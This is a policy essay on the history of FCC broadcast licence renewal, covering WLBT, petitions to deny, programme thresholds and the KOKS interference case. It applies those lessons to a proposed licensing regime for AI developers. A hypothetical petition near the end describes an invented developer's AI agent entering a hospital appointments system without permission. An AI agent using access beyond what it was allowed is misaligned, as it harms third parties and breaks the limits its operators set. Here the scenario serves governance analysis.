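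From 1973 stations also had to tell their audiences about these duties and invite comments. In the FCC's *Formulation of Rules and Policies Relating to the Renewal of Broadcast Licenses* (1973), one broadcaster predicted that the announcements would bring 165,000 letters a year in the 22 largest markets, while a station that had tried them reported one postcard and many crank calls. The FCC went ahead because most petitioners had not raised their complaints with the station until its renewal was near. The United Church of Christ, whose communications office campaigned for listeners' rights, said this was because stations generally ignored complaints in the middle of a term. If so, the approach of renewal mattered more than the invitation to comment in getting stations to respond.

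### The FCC's refusal to set numbers

A station could carry out its survey conscientiously and still broadcast very little about the problems it found. In 1973 the commissioners told their staff to send them any renewal application that proposed too little news, public affairs and other non-entertainment programming. The thresholds were 8% of airtime for AM radio, 6% for FM and 10% for television. A station that fell short could still keep its licence after the commissioners reviewed its application.

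An FCC official told GAO that virtually all applicants either met the thresholds or gave an acceptable reason for missing them. The thresholds led to only one hearing in the 1970s. It concerned WQAL-FM, a music station in Cleveland, which had proposed 2.9% and had broadcast a public-affairs programme at 4:30 in the morning after promising it for 7:30. The FCC ordered the hearing in March 1978. A week later the station raised its proposal above 6%, and it eventually received a one-year renewal.

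Commissioner Robert Wells had predicted this kind of reaction in 1971, when he said that no owner of a station worth millions would risk falling below a numerical floor. He was opposing a more ambitious plan, under which the FCC would have used numbers to define "substantial" service by a television station. For a network affiliate, the figures were 8–10% news, 3–5% public affairs and 10–15% local programmes. A station that met them would have gained a presumption in its favour, but a challenger could still have shown that it had ignored an issue of great public concern. A station that missed them could have pointed to the exceptional quality of its programmes.

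The FCC dropped the plan in March 1977, calling it "a simplistic, superficial approach". It argued that percentages could not measure quality, that some stations would spread the same money over more hours, and that rivals would still argue about what the figures proved. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the law did not require the FCC to adopt numerical standards.

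GAO thought the FCC should adopt them anyway. Its best evidence was a June 1978 renewal that the commissioners had granted by four votes to three. The majority found service that deserved "a plus of major significance", while the minority looked at the same programmes and found a record between mediocre and average that deserved a substantial demerit. If commissioners could disagree this much about a finished record, a station could hardly know what they expected of it, or a challenger what to prove.

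GAO also tested whether the FCC could set fair numerical requirements for different kinds of station. In a random sample of 250 television stations, six facts about a station, including its size, profitability and whether it belonged to a network, accounted for 59% of the variation in the share of time given to news, but only 15% of the variation in the share given to public affairs. The FCC could therefore have adjusted a news requirement to a station's circumstances, but GAO concluded that a separate public-affairs requirement would probably have to be the same for every station.

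Stations could also game the categories. WSWG, a radio station in Mississippi, counted the Miss Hospitality Pageant as public affairs. It had promised public affairs 5.1% of its time and delivered 0.9%. KDIG in San Diego had promised 1.1% and delivered nothing for most of its term. Both lost their licences. WJAM in Alabama had promised 8.23% and reported 2.34%, but it kept its licence because an administrative judge found that it had acted in good faith. Chamberlin concluded that the difference was motive, since the FCC believed that the stations that lost their licences had never intended to keep their promises.

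The FCC abolished most of these requirements in the 1980s, ending ascertainment and the programme thresholds for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984. Stations still had to address local issues and list the programmes that did so, but the FCC no longer specified how much was enough. The main exception has been children's television, for which the FCC adopted a guideline of three hours a week in 1996. For most other programming, the public-interest part of section 309(k) has set almost no measurable requirements.

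### An incumbent's record against a rival's promises

Until 1996, a station seeking renewal could face a competing applicant as well as objections. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court required the FCC to compare applicants in a single hearing when it could license only one. The Communications Act gave an incumbent no right to its frequency after its licence expired and no preference over a newcomer. But the FCC wanted good licensees to be able to rely on renewal.

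The criteria the FCC adopted in 1965 for choosing among applicants for new stations favoured those who owned no other media and would run the station themselves. Successful broadcasters had often bought other outlets, so a newcomer challenging a renewal started with an advantage. But unlike the incumbent, the newcomer had no record of serving the station's audience and could offer only a plan. GAO reported that the two sides argued over who would provide more public-service programming, which encouraged both to inflate their proposals.

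The FCC (1970) tried to solve the problem with a separate policy for incumbents. If a station's programmes had been "substantially attuned" to local needs and it had no serious deficiencies, the FCC would renew its licence without comparing it with the rival applicant. The D.C. Circuit ended the policy in *Citizens Communications Center et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971). Judge J. Skelly Wright objected that the policy reduced the comparative hearing to a single issue, the incumbent's past performance, when the law entitled each applicant to a full comparison. The court agreed that the public would suffer if good licensees could not reasonably expect renewal, but said only "superior" performance should earn an incumbent a major advantage.

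The FCC (1971) acknowledged two months later that it had to hold a single full hearing on all relevant criteria. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit added that the FCC could not use the 1970 policy for any purpose and that merely "substantial" service did not justify almost automatic renewal.

In practice, incumbents kept winning. In *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the renewal of KHJ-TV in Los Angeles. The FCC had preferred the incumbent after a full comparison, although it found that the station's service was not superior. In 1976 the FCC renewed a Florida television licence because it found the station's service "substantially above the level of mediocre", even though the challenger was ahead on other criteria, including diversity of ownership.

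In *Central Florida Enterprises v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit overturned that renewal in September 1978. It held that only a superior record could support an expectation of renewal, and that even then the FCC had to weigh everything else. In January 1979 the court refused the FCC's request for a rehearing but amended its opinion. GAO read the amended opinion as no longer requiring superior service and as leaving the FCC free to develop a separate policy for contests between incumbents and newcomers. The FCC renewed the licence again, and in 1982 the court let the renewal stand. The Supreme Court had also shown some sympathy for incumbents in a 1978 ruling (reproduced by Justia), observing that Congress seemed to have approved of judging them on a somewhat different basis from new applicants.

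The incumbent's advantage became known as renewal expectancy. There is a good argument for it, which is that GAO thought it unrealistic to expect the FCC to weigh an incumbent's known record against a newcomer's promise. The contests were also expensive, and in one that lasted five years the two sides reportedly spent $3.5 million. They seemed to achieve little, because between 60% and 66% of the station managers GAO surveyed said that a possible rival had little or no influence on their programmes or other practices. That doesn't prove that competition could never have worked, because by 1979 only one incumbent had ever lost its licence to a rival in this way, so managers had little reason to worry. In 1976 the FCC asked Congress to abolish the contests, and Congress did so twenty years later.

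AI licensing would mostly avoid this problem, since a regulator could license every developer that qualified. Comparing developers' records could still be useful, though. The FCC rejected a "superior" service standard partly because it would defeat itself if every station improved, but in AI safety the aim would be for every developer to improve. If one developer found a practical way to stop thieves copying its models, the regulator could expect the others to match it by their next renewal.

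### Character and misconduct outside broadcasting

The FCC also considers whether a licensee has the character to hold a licence. Section 308(b) of the Communications Act gives it this power, and policy statements from 1986 and 1990 explain how the FCC would use it. The FCC (2026) repeated the character requirement in May, when it opened renewal proceedings for Bridge News, which holds 83 television licences, during an investigation into unauthorised transfers of control.

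Lying to the FCC and breaking broadcasting law count directly against a licensee's character. Misconduct elsewhere generally counts only if a court or another agency has already ruled on it. The main examples are felony convictions, fraud against a government body, and antitrust violations involving the mass media. The FCC then considers how serious and recent the misconduct was, whether the owners or managers took part, and what the company has done to prevent a repetition. It has left itself room to act before any such ruling when the conduct is exceptionally shocking. (A petition against a Fox station in Philadelphia relied on the character policy, citing a court's findings about false statements on Fox's cable news channel.)

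Requiring a ruling from another body protects a company from losing its licence over an unproven allegation. This requirement would work less well for AI, because few lawsuits or prosecutions would finish within a one-year licence term. But an AI regulator should copy the rule against lying to it. The regulator would depend on the developer for much of its evidence about training, testing and security, so if the developer lied, the regulator could not reliably tell whether the developer was meeting the other conditions of the licence.

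### Measurable conditions for an AI licence

An AI statute could replace "public interest" with more specific conditions. The most obvious concern security, evaluations, incident reports and the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, a document that explains how the developer will assess and control dangerous abilities. An inspector could check part of each condition, but the rest would need judgement.

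| Condition | What an inspector could check | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Access controls; whether hired testers can steal the model | Whether the defences would stop a hostile state |
| Evaluations | Which tests the developer ran, when, and on which version | Whether the tests would reveal the danger |
| Incident reports | Whether the developer reported on time | Which events count, and whether a lack of reports means a lack of incidents |
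| Own safety framework | Whether the developer did what it had promised | Whether the promises were good enough |

State laws already cover parts of the middle column. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure.

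None of these laws makes a developer show that its precautions are sufficient, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a mid-2026 paper by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation. The paper says that no law then in force or proposed required safety practices to address the risks adequately. New York came close to such a requirement in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

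Requiring a developer to follow its own framework resembles the FCC's comparison of promises with performance, and it has the same weakness, because a licensee held to its promises has a reason to promise less. California lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. ARI reported that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, with no external standard to prevent it. The FCC's programme thresholds at least discouraged stations from promising almost nothing, but the state laws have no equivalent for AI safety.

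Copying section 309(k) would cause another problem, because the FCC judges a station on its record over the preceding term. A developer may have managed last year's model well and be about to release a far more dangerous one, so an AI regulator would also have to look ahead. If the renewal decision included tests of the next model, the regulator would not have to rely entirely on promises, as the FCC did with newcomers.

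### How broad the standard should be

The best argument for a broad standard is that nobody can list every important danger in advance. If an AI law covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons, a developer could meet every condition while its chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. Doctors, teachers or parents might see this before the regulator did, but their evidence would be irrelevant to the test. Under a broad standard, they could present that evidence without waiting for a new rule. A developer would also find it harder to satisfy the wording of a condition while defeating its purpose, as WSWG did with its pageant.

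A broad standard can be both weak and unpredictable. Chamberlin argued that the FCC could hardly punish a station for falling below "significant" or "substantial" service when nobody knew what those words required. Instead, it put pressure on licensees through letters, paperwork and the threat of an expensive hearing. WQAL's owner complained that officials could selectively set off unseen "land mines" in the path of licensees. An AI developer would have the same complaint if officials could decide that its model's political answers were against the public interest.

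The government already exercises some discretion over AI releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI called this a de facto licensing scheme and urged Congress to set clear standards and a fair procedure for restricting a model. Its proposal would require the government, rather than developers alone, to set those standards.

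The plan that the FCC abandoned in 1977 is a better starting point for AI than a checklist or an undefined public interest standard. An AI law could set minimum conditions for security, testing and incident reporting. A developer that met them would have a presumption in its favour, and one that missed them would have to justify itself. A challenger could overcome the presumption with specific evidence that the developer's precautions were inadequate for a serious risk, including one the conditions did not cover. The parties could still dispute what counts as adequate, but they would be arguing about the developer's precautions and the harm they should prevent. The FCC feared that parties would keep arguing despite the numbers, but that is less of an objection here because some of those arguments might expose dangers the regulator had missed.

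## Who may file a petition to deny, and what it must show

Until 1966, viewers could complain about a television station but had no right to oppose the renewal of its licence. The FCC recognised as opponents only businesses that would lose money from a renewal and stations whose signals it would disrupt. Audiences won the right to take part through a dispute over WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi. The challengers had unusually good evidence, yet almost sixteen years passed before a new permanent owner took over the station.

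### The WLBT case

WLBT went on the air in 1953 as an affiliate of the NBC network. Black people made up almost 45% of the population in its main service area, but the station employed none of them, and the only Sunday services it broadcast came from a white church, according to *Changing Channels*, a history of the case (Mills, 2004). In 1962 its manager, Fred Beard, argued on air against the admission of James Meredith, the first Black student at the University of Mississippi. For years the station refused to give Medgar Evers time to answer its programmes on desegregation. Evers, who ran the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, finally appeared in May 1963, a few weeks before a gunman killed him.

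The FCC had known of complaints about the station since 1955, when the NAACP accused Beard of racial bias. Viewers also complained that WLBT had cut off a network programme featuring the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and put up a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". The FCC asked the station for comment and received a general denial. It held up the station's 1958 renewal over this and later complaints, then granted the full three years because it considered the failures isolated. After the Meredith editorials, it sent two investigators to Mississippi.

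Everett Parker, who ran the communications office of the United Church of Christ, wanted stronger evidence than complaints. He trained a group of white Jackson residents, who monitored WLBT's programmes from 1 to 7 March 1964. On 15 April his office and two Black leaders from Mississippi, Aaron Henry and the Reverend Robert L. T. Smith, petitioned the FCC to deny the station's renewal. They cited the monitoring to support their charge that WLBT gave Black people and institutions far less airtime than others and generally treated them with disrespect.

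The FCC dismissed the petition in May 1965 because the petitioners had no greater stake in the station than any other member of the public. It still considered their evidence, and called whether to order a hearing "a close question". It then voted four to two to renew the licence for one year, on condition that WLBT stop discriminating. It reasoned that Jackson urgently needed a well-run station. Henry Geller, the FCC lawyer who drafted the decision, told Mills years later that he had argued for a hearing and that the reasoning was "really totally wrong".

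The D.C. Circuit reversed the FCC in March 1966 in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC*. Judge Warren Burger pointed out that the FCC's rule let a manufacturer oppose a station merely because the station's owner sold competing appliances, but did not let the station's viewers oppose it. He thought the FCC could not monitor thousands of stations itself. It also could not rely on rival broadcasters to object, since they might prefer a weak competitor or hope the station would not oppose their own renewals. Unless viewers could take part, he thought, perhaps nobody would raise a station's failings effectively.

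The FCC had warned that a "host of parties" would overwhelm it. Burger expected the cost of litigation to prevent that, and allowed the FCC to limit participation to responsible representatives of the audience and to combine similar petitions. No other group tried to join the case. The court also ordered a hearing, because the FCC had found only that renewing WLBT's licence would serve the public if the station changed its ways, and WLBT denied having done anything wrong.

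At the hearing in Jackson in May 1967, lawyers for the FCC and the station questioned Black viewers closely about when they had complained and to whom. One viewer had telephoned the station when a report on a lunch-counter sit-in disappeared from the screen, and testified that the man who answered admitted cutting it off. The hearing examiner struck out the man's reply as hearsay because the viewer did not know who the man was. The examiner also called the monitoring study worthless.

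The FCC accepted his conclusions and renewed the licence for three years by five votes to two. *In re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1968), the majority decision, described the study as little more than a list of local programmes with summaries of some of them. It found one proven breach of the fairness doctrine, which concerned a month of advertisements for the segregationist Citizens Council. It also credited the station with improvements since 1964, including more Black participants and religious programmes. The study covered only one week of a three-year term, so the FCC had some reason for caution. But the FCC had no comparable study of its own, and it had placed the burden of proof on the church for the two main programming issues.

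The D.C. Circuit vacated the renewal in June 1969. Burger (1969), in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC*, held that the burden was on the station, which had already failed to persuade the FCC that it deserved a full term. He compared the petitioners to witnesses who bring evidence of a crime to a prosecutor, who must then investigate. The FCC had instead remained passive, with what he called "a curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee". The court concluded that the FCC had handled the case too badly to repair the record, and ordered it to invite new applications. It did not find that the church had proved its charges, or that WLBT's owner was unfit to apply again.

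The FCC argued that the law kept the old licence in effect until the FCC made a final decision. Two of the judges answered that Congress probably did not intend to let a licensee keep operating indefinitely just because the FCC could not conduct a proper hearing. This is a useful limit on that rule, although it helped the church only after five years of litigation.

In June 1971 an interim operator with a racially integrated board took over WLBT, and it later appointed the first Black station manager in the country. Five groups competed for the permanent licence. An administrative judge chose one, but the FCC reopened the case over evidence that one of that group's directors might have lied. The main contenders merged, received the licence in December 1979 and took control in January 1980, with Aaron Henry as chairman. It had taken about seven years to remove the old licensee, and it took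 more than eight to choose a permanent successor. An AI regulator could avoid the second delay, because refusing one developer a licence would not oblige it to find a replacement.

### From a petition to a hearing

Today a station applies for renewal four months before its licence expires, and a petition to deny must reach the FCC at least one month before expiry. Challengers therefore have about three months to study the application and respond. Those who miss the deadline can still send an informal objection until the FCC acts on the application.

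A petitioner must also have standing. According to the FCC's *Public Participation in the License Renewal Process*, a guide for the 2019 to 2023 renewals, the petitioner must be a competitor, a regular listener or viewer, or someone else with a real stake in the result. Viewers usually meet this requirement more easily than distant companies. In a case that reached the D.C. Circuit (2002), the broadcaster New World conceded that it lacked standing to petition against another company's station and filed an informal objection instead.

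A petitioner must then give specific facts, supported by an affidavit (a sworn written statement) from someone with personal knowledge of them. Facts that the FCC can take as established, such as those in official records, need no affidavit. The petitioner must also send the station a copy of the petition. Congress tightened these rules in 1960, when it moved the main opportunity to object from after the grant of a licence to before it. Before then, challengers could rely on general statements and on what they believed to be true. The Senate committee wanted a "substantially stronger showing".

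The FCC assesses those facts in two steps, which the D.C. Circuit explained in *Astroline* in 1988. First, the FCC looks only at the petition and its affidavits, and asks whether the facts, if true, would make granting the application contrary to the public interest. If so, the petitioner has a prima facie case. In an earlier dispute over a cellular radio permit, the same court had compared this step to a judge deciding whether a reasonable jury could find for one side on the evidence that side had presented.

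At the second step, the FCC considers everything before it, including the licensee's answer, and decides whether a "substantial and material" question of fact remains. A question is material if the answer could affect whether the grant would serve the public interest. It is substantial if the evidence leaves enough doubt to justify further inquiry. Under section 309(e) of the Communications Act, the FCC must designate the application for a hearing if such a question remains or if, for any other reason, it cannot find that a grant would serve the public interest.

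Astroline itself passed both steps. It owned a television station in Hartford, Connecticut, and opposed the transfer of a competing station from Arnold Chase to a company owned mainly by his relatives, which already controlled two Hartford radio stations. FCC rules restricted such combinations. The family said it had not settled on the plan until autumn 1985, after the television station had lost money. But Oberdorfer (1988), in *Astroline Communications Co. Ltd. Partnership v. F.C.C*, noted that the stations had shared finances, services and sales staff, and that in 1984 Chase's company had told the FCC of his relatives' tentative decision to invest. The court reversed the FCC's refusal to hold a hearing. Unlike most citizens' groups, Astroline had a commercial reason to pay for the case and could draw some of its best evidence from the other side's own filings.

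A challenger who obtains a hearing may still have to carry the burden of proof. The applicant normally carries it, but section 309(e) lets the FCC decide who carries it on issues that a petition has raised. The church's success in the 1969 dispute over the burden therefore depended partly on the earlier one-year renewal, which had already cast doubt on WLBT's record.

### Why the Washington and Columbus petitions failed

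Sixteen community leaders in Washington, D.C., petitioned the FCC in September 1969 to deny WMAL-TV's licence renewal. They complained about the station's survey of community needs, its statements to the FCC, its programmes, its employment of Black people, and its owner's control of a newspaper and two radio stations. The FCC renewed the licence without a hearing, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in June 1972. In *Stone v. Federal Communications Commission*, Wilkey (1972) wrote that the petition lacked what the church had offered against WLBT, including a week of monitored broadcasts, a long history of complaints, and facts that pointed to a policy of discrimination.

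On programming, this criticism was fair. The petitioners argued that WMAL's programmes served Black viewers badly, but they mostly did not identify particular programmes or show that the station treated white people better. The parties agreed on what the station had broadcast and disagreed only about whether it was good enough. The court held that the FCC did not need a hearing to draw a conclusion from undisputed facts.

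The petitioners did better on the survey of community needs. Wilkey accepted that the station's first survey was probably half-hearted and contrary to FCC policy. But the station used the petition as a guide to fixing it, and in May 1970, eight months after the petition, submitted a new survey of 104 community leaders. The rules allowed this amendment because the FCC had not yet ordered a hearing, and the FCC judged the station on the new survey instead.

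Their most specific evidence was about the station's honesty. WMAL had told the FCC that its staff maintained a "close personal association" with named community leaders as a "daily and continuing activity". Eight of those leaders swore that this was untrue of them. The station answered with affidavits from its staff, and the FCC decided that the wording might be careless but was not a deliberate attempt to deceive. The court deferred to that decision. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because whether someone meant to mislead is a question of fact, and cross-examining the people who wrote the application would have been a sensible way to answer it.

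When the petitioners asked the judges to reconsider, the court called their effort "successful public intervention" because it had forced WMAL to carry out a proper survey. The judges warned that a station that repeatedly waited for a petition before obeying the rules could face a hearing for bad faith. WMAL still kept its licence. The magazine Broadcasting (1972) reported that the ruling might have been a turning point against petitions to deny.

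The Columbus Broadcasting Coalition ran into similar trouble in Ohio when it petitioned in August 1970 against three commonly owned stations, WBNS-AM, WBNS-FM and WBNS-TV. The FCC accepted that the coalition had filed on time and, as a group of local organisations, had standing. The coalition objected that only 12% of the community leaders the stations had surveyed were Black, that the stations had ignored the more active local groups, and that much of the survey was out of date.

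The FCC conceded in *In Re Applications of RadiOhio, Inc* (1973) that some of these objections were valid. But it held that the stations had cured the defects by interviewing another 100 community leaders and 208 members of the public in spring 1971. To pursue the issue further, the coalition needed specific evidence that the stations had abused their discretion in choosing whom to interview, or had left out a significant part of the community. It had not supplied any. The FCC adopted its decision in December 1972, more than two years into a three-year term, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the renewals in 1974.

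The coalition also struggled with the timetable. FCC rules gave the stations ten days to answer the petition and the coalition five more to reply. The coalition asked for six extra weeks and tried unsuccessfully to negotiate a settlement. When it filed its reply in November, it submitted too few copies and added a supplement and a list of corrections. The FCC accepted the papers but said it would not normally be so generous.

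### Facts the petitioner needs a hearing to get

A challenger must have specific facts to obtain a hearing, but ordinarily cannot use discovery (the power to make the other side produce documents and answer questions) until the FCC has ordered one. The rule is circular when the necessary facts are in the licensee's files or known only to its staff.

The petitioners against WMAL, for example, pointed out that about 7% of its employees were Black in a city that was 70% Black. The court thought the metropolitan area, which was 24% Black, was a fairer comparison and found the figure reasonable. Under FCC policy, hiring numbers did not normally justify a hearing without an instance of discrimination or evidence of a conscious policy of exclusion. A rejected applicant might know of an instance, but evidence of a policy would more likely be in personnel files, which the petitioners could not demand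 without a hearing.

Challengers have some ways around this. When the Committee for Open Media petitioned against KRON-TV in San Francisco in 1971, the FCC dismissed its petition for lacking specific facts and affidavits. The group replied that it had little to work with, because the station's only renewal application dated from 1968. Robinson (1976), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Committee for Open Media v. Federal Communications Commission*, answered that anyone could consult the station's public file and programme logs, or monitor its broadcasts. That answer is reasonable for complaints about programmes, but poor for complaints about motives, hiring decisions or private instructions to staff.

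The circularity has a purpose, because if any accusation opened a company's files, rivals could use petitions to search for trade secrets or to impose costs. Congress also worried about objectors who wanted only to delay a licence for selfish reasons. The FCC can get around the circularity by investigating for itself, as it did in Mississippi. An AI regulator would need to do this much more often, since the developer would hold most of the evidence. A petitioner who had found one suspicious fact could then prompt an investigation without first proving the whole case.

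### Who an AI system affects

A television signal reaches a limited area, which makes its audience fairly easy to identify. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users in many countries. If each of them could petition as a regular viewer can, the standing requirement would filter out few petitioners. Burger's idea of responsible representatives would work better. A patients' association, trade union or consumer group could file for many users, and the regulator could combine petitions that made the same point.

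A rule limited to users would still leave out the people with the most at stake. An AI system can help somebody attack a hospital whose patients have never used the system, or make a fake recording of a person who has never heard of it. The worst dangers, such as a biological weapon, threaten everyone. Barring bystanders from petitioning would repeat the FCC's mistake from before 1966, when it admitted an appliance dealer but excluded the audience. Bystanders should qualify if they can describe a particular harm to themselves, or a credible way the developer's conduct would cause one.

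Rival developers should also be allowed to file petitions. They have the expertise to spot a misleading safety test and the money to litigate, and the courts have long treated a broadcaster's competitors as representatives of the public interest, whatever their motives. Since rivals might petition just to cause delay, the regulator should make them disclose their commercial interests. It could not rely on them alone, because large developers may prefer not to set a strict precedent that would apply to their own renewals.

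Foreign groups are the hardest case. If a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, people in Kenya may notice long before an American regulator does, and the fault may reveal a weakness in the English version. But a foreign government could use a local organisation as cover to obtain information about an American developer. A sensible compromise would let foreign groups submit sworn evidence, but require them to join an American petitioner before taking part in a hearing or seeing confidential material.

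Congress could let an agency hear all these groups, because the constitutional limits on who may sue apply to federal courts and not to agencies. Appealing the agency's decision in court would be harder. In the 1966 WLBT case, the parties assumed that the same rules governed standing before the FCC and in court. The Supreme Court has since developed a stricter test, set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A person must show that the challenged conduct caused them a concrete and particular injury, and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy it. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court held that doctors who did not prescribe an abortion drug could not challenge the rules for its use. It also rejected the argument that somebody must always have standing. Burger had given a similar argument as one of his reasons for admitting WLBT's viewers.

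A user whom the product had already injured, or a company whose computers an AI agent had broken into, could probably meet this test if the harm was likely to recur. People who feared a future catastrophe would find it much harder. The D.C. Circuit sometimes accepts a risk as an injury. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), it let the group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because the rule would probably give two to four of its nearly half a million members skin cancer. Nobody can offer a comparable figure for an engineered pandemic. The developer could also argue that refusing its licence would not reduce the risk while similar models remained available.

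This is a serious obstacle to copying the broadcast system. The church lost before the FCC twice and won only because it could appeal. If an AI law let worried citizens file petitions but the courts would not hear their appeals, the regulator could dismiss their petitions as lightly as the FCC dismissed the church's.

### A hypothetical petition against an AI developer

Suppose that Congress gives AI developers one-year licences and copies the FCC's procedure for renewing them. To keep its licence, a developer must take adequate precautions, follow its own safety framework and report serious incidents. An invented hospital group, Tri-County, files this petition on 20 November against an invented developer, Halden, whose licence expires on 31 December:

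> 1. On 3 March and 9 May, an AI agent made by Halden entered our appointments system without permission while working for one of Halden's customers. Our network administrator swears to the attached logs.
> 2. We informed Halden of each intrusion within a day. We can find no report of either in the regulator's public register.
> 3. Halden released the agent before finishing the cybersecurity tests that its safety framework required. A newspaper has quoted a former employee as saying so.
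> 4. Halden's next model will be more capable, so renewing the licence would endanger hospitals throughout the country.

Tri-County is on time and has standing, since the agent entered its own computers. The table follows each paragraph through the remaining steps.

| Paragraph | Specific facts from personal knowledge? | Prima facie case? | Factual dispute after Halden answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
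| 1. Intrusions | Yes | Perhaps, though the regulator might call two intrusions isolated | No, if Halden admits them and says it has fixed the fault |
| 2. Missing reports | Partly; Tri-County knows what it told Halden, but not what Halden told the regulator | Yes, if the law required a report | No, if Halden reported in confidence; otherwise the regulator can check its own files |
| 3. Unfinished tests | No; **fails here** | Not reached | Not reached |
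| 4. Next model | No; **fails here** as a prediction | Not reached | Not reached |

The accusation in paragraph 3 is probably the most important, but it fails because nobody with personal knowledge has sworn to it. The former employee could fix this with an affidavit, but might be sued for breach of confidence. An expert's sworn analysis might make paragraph 4 sufficient if the expert could test the next model, but Halden has not released it.

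That leaves the intrusions. Halden could admit them, blame the customer's settings, and file an engineer's affidavit that it corrected the fault in June. It could also amend its safety framework to cover the problem, as WMAL amended its survey. The regulator could then say that the facts are undisputed and that it needs no hearing to decide whether Halden's precautions are adequate. On the reasoning in *Stone*, a court would probably agree. Paragraph 1 would therefore fail at the last step before a hearing, even though everything in it is true.

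The result could change if Tri-County also had logs of a third intrusion, in August. The logs would contradict the engineer's affidavit on a fact that mattered to the decision, and the regulator would have good reason to order a hearing. Tri-County could then use discovery to ask for the test records behind paragraph 3, which it otherwise could not make Halden produce.

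## What challengers can find out about a licensee

Tri-County, the invented hospital group, could swear to what an AI agent had done on the group's computers, but not to what had happened inside Halden. Broadcast challengers face the same limit. They can record what a station does in public and read the documents it has to publish, but for anything else they need a body that can make the company answer, such as a court, the FCC or another agency. Whether outsiders could be a real check on an AI developer depends a good deal on how much broadcast challengers have achieved without that help.

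### What anyone could see or hear

Monitoring WLBT took the church's trained volunteers a week, but residents of Poplar Bluff, Missouri, could see a local station's fault on their own televisions. KOKS, a religious FM station, went on the air there in September 1988 from a tower beside the home of its managers, Donald and Nina Stewart. Its signal was so strong that it overwhelmed nearby radio and television sets, which engineers call blanketing. FCC rules require a new station to resolve, at its own expense, the blanketing complaints it receives in its first year from homes near the tower, which for KOKS meant within about 2.45 miles.

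Two residents, Jean Hillis and Doris Smith, petitioned the FCC to deny the station's renewal in December 1989. They submitted more than 900 complaints and accused the licensee of misleading the FCC about the problem. In October 1990, FCC staff ordered the station to satisfy 220 of the complainants within 120 days. The licensee reported the following February that it had visited 105 homes and completely cleared up reception in 90 of them.

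Hillis and Smith then collected 81 notarised statements from neighbours on the list of 220, of whom 65 had received a visit. These residents swore that normal reception had not returned. According to the FCC's *Hearing Designation Order* (1992), the two accounts differed so much that the staff sent engineers to 14 of the disputed homes to compare reception with KOKS on and off the air. In eight homes the picture improved markedly when the station was off. The engineers also found that KOKS had fitted at most one filter in each home and had done nothing about radios. At the station they found an unauthorised antenna and a transmitter whose true power the managers did not know, problems a neighbour would have had trouble detecting.

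The FCC held that Hillis and Smith had made a prima facie case. It ordered a hearing in May 1992 and put the burden of proof on the licensee, although it had never before considered blanketing as a ground for refusing renewal. Hillis and Smith relied on notarised complaint forms from many of their neighbours, without a finding by any court or other agency.

The residents prevailed at the hearing on the interference but not on their claim that the station had been dishonest. An administrative judge renewed the licence for one year in 1993 and imposed a $10,000 fine. In the FCC's *Decision* (1994), the agency's Review Board upheld the renewal and cut the fine to $1,000. The Board accepted that Nina Stewart, who had dealt with almost a thousand complaints alone, had been careless rather than deceitful. She had also received wrong advice, some of it from FCC staff, about whether she had to restore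 channel 6, which accounted for as many as 60% of the complaints. The residents could testify about what they saw on their own screens, but they had no way to show what Stewart had intended when she wrote her reports.

The interference continued. FCC inspectors found it in at least eight homes in August 1995, and for the next 25 years the FCC neither granted nor refused the station's renewal applications. In 2009 Smith complained about the interference, the tower's lighting and the station's power, and the licensee did not reply until 2017. When she reported in early 2018 that most of the tower lights had failed, field agents confirmed that the top light and five of the six side lights were out. She also said that television interference had stopped only because the station was operating below its authorised power. The station was authorised for 100,000 watts, but an agent later found that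 its main transmitter was broken and its backup could produce 450 watts.

In a settlement that FCC staff adopted in an *Order* (2020), the licensee admitted violations over about 25 years. Its new managers agreed to reduce the station's authorised power to 30,000 watts and to lose the licence automatically if they failed a year's probation. They passed, and the FCC renewed the licence with conditions in 2023. Radio World reported that the FCC rejected Smith's last objection, that nobody had reimbursed her for the satellite television she had bought because of KOKS. Her evidence had been good enough from the beginning, but the FCC did not act on it promptly.

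The FCC gives careless observation much less weight. The challenger Grace Orthodox claimed that the California station KPQS had been off the air for a year and a half. Grace Orthodox said it had tried to receive the signal in Modesto "perhaps every week", but did not say where in Modesto or on what receiver. The station answered with power bills and statements from employees, and Radio World reported that the FCC's staff found the claim unsubstantiated.

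A change that any listener could hear also helped start the case against WSWG, the Mississippi station that later lost its licence. The licensee had pledged to keep playing rhythm and blues. In March 1971 it told the FCC that it had switched to country music because it was losing money, and it dismissed three Black announcers and hired two white ones. A citizens' group complained. After its own field investigation, the FCC ordered the licensee to apply for renewal early.

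### What stations had to publish

Every station keeps a public file, which has been online since 2018. It includes lists of the station's programmes about local issues and, for a noncommercial station like KOKS, the names of its donors. A challenger can easily see when a document is missing. KOKS had no programme lists in its file in 1992, and parts of the file were still missing after it went online. But the FCC said in 1992 that the problems with the file, the antenna and the tower lights would not have justified a hearing by themselves. It considered them because it was already holding a hearing about the interference.

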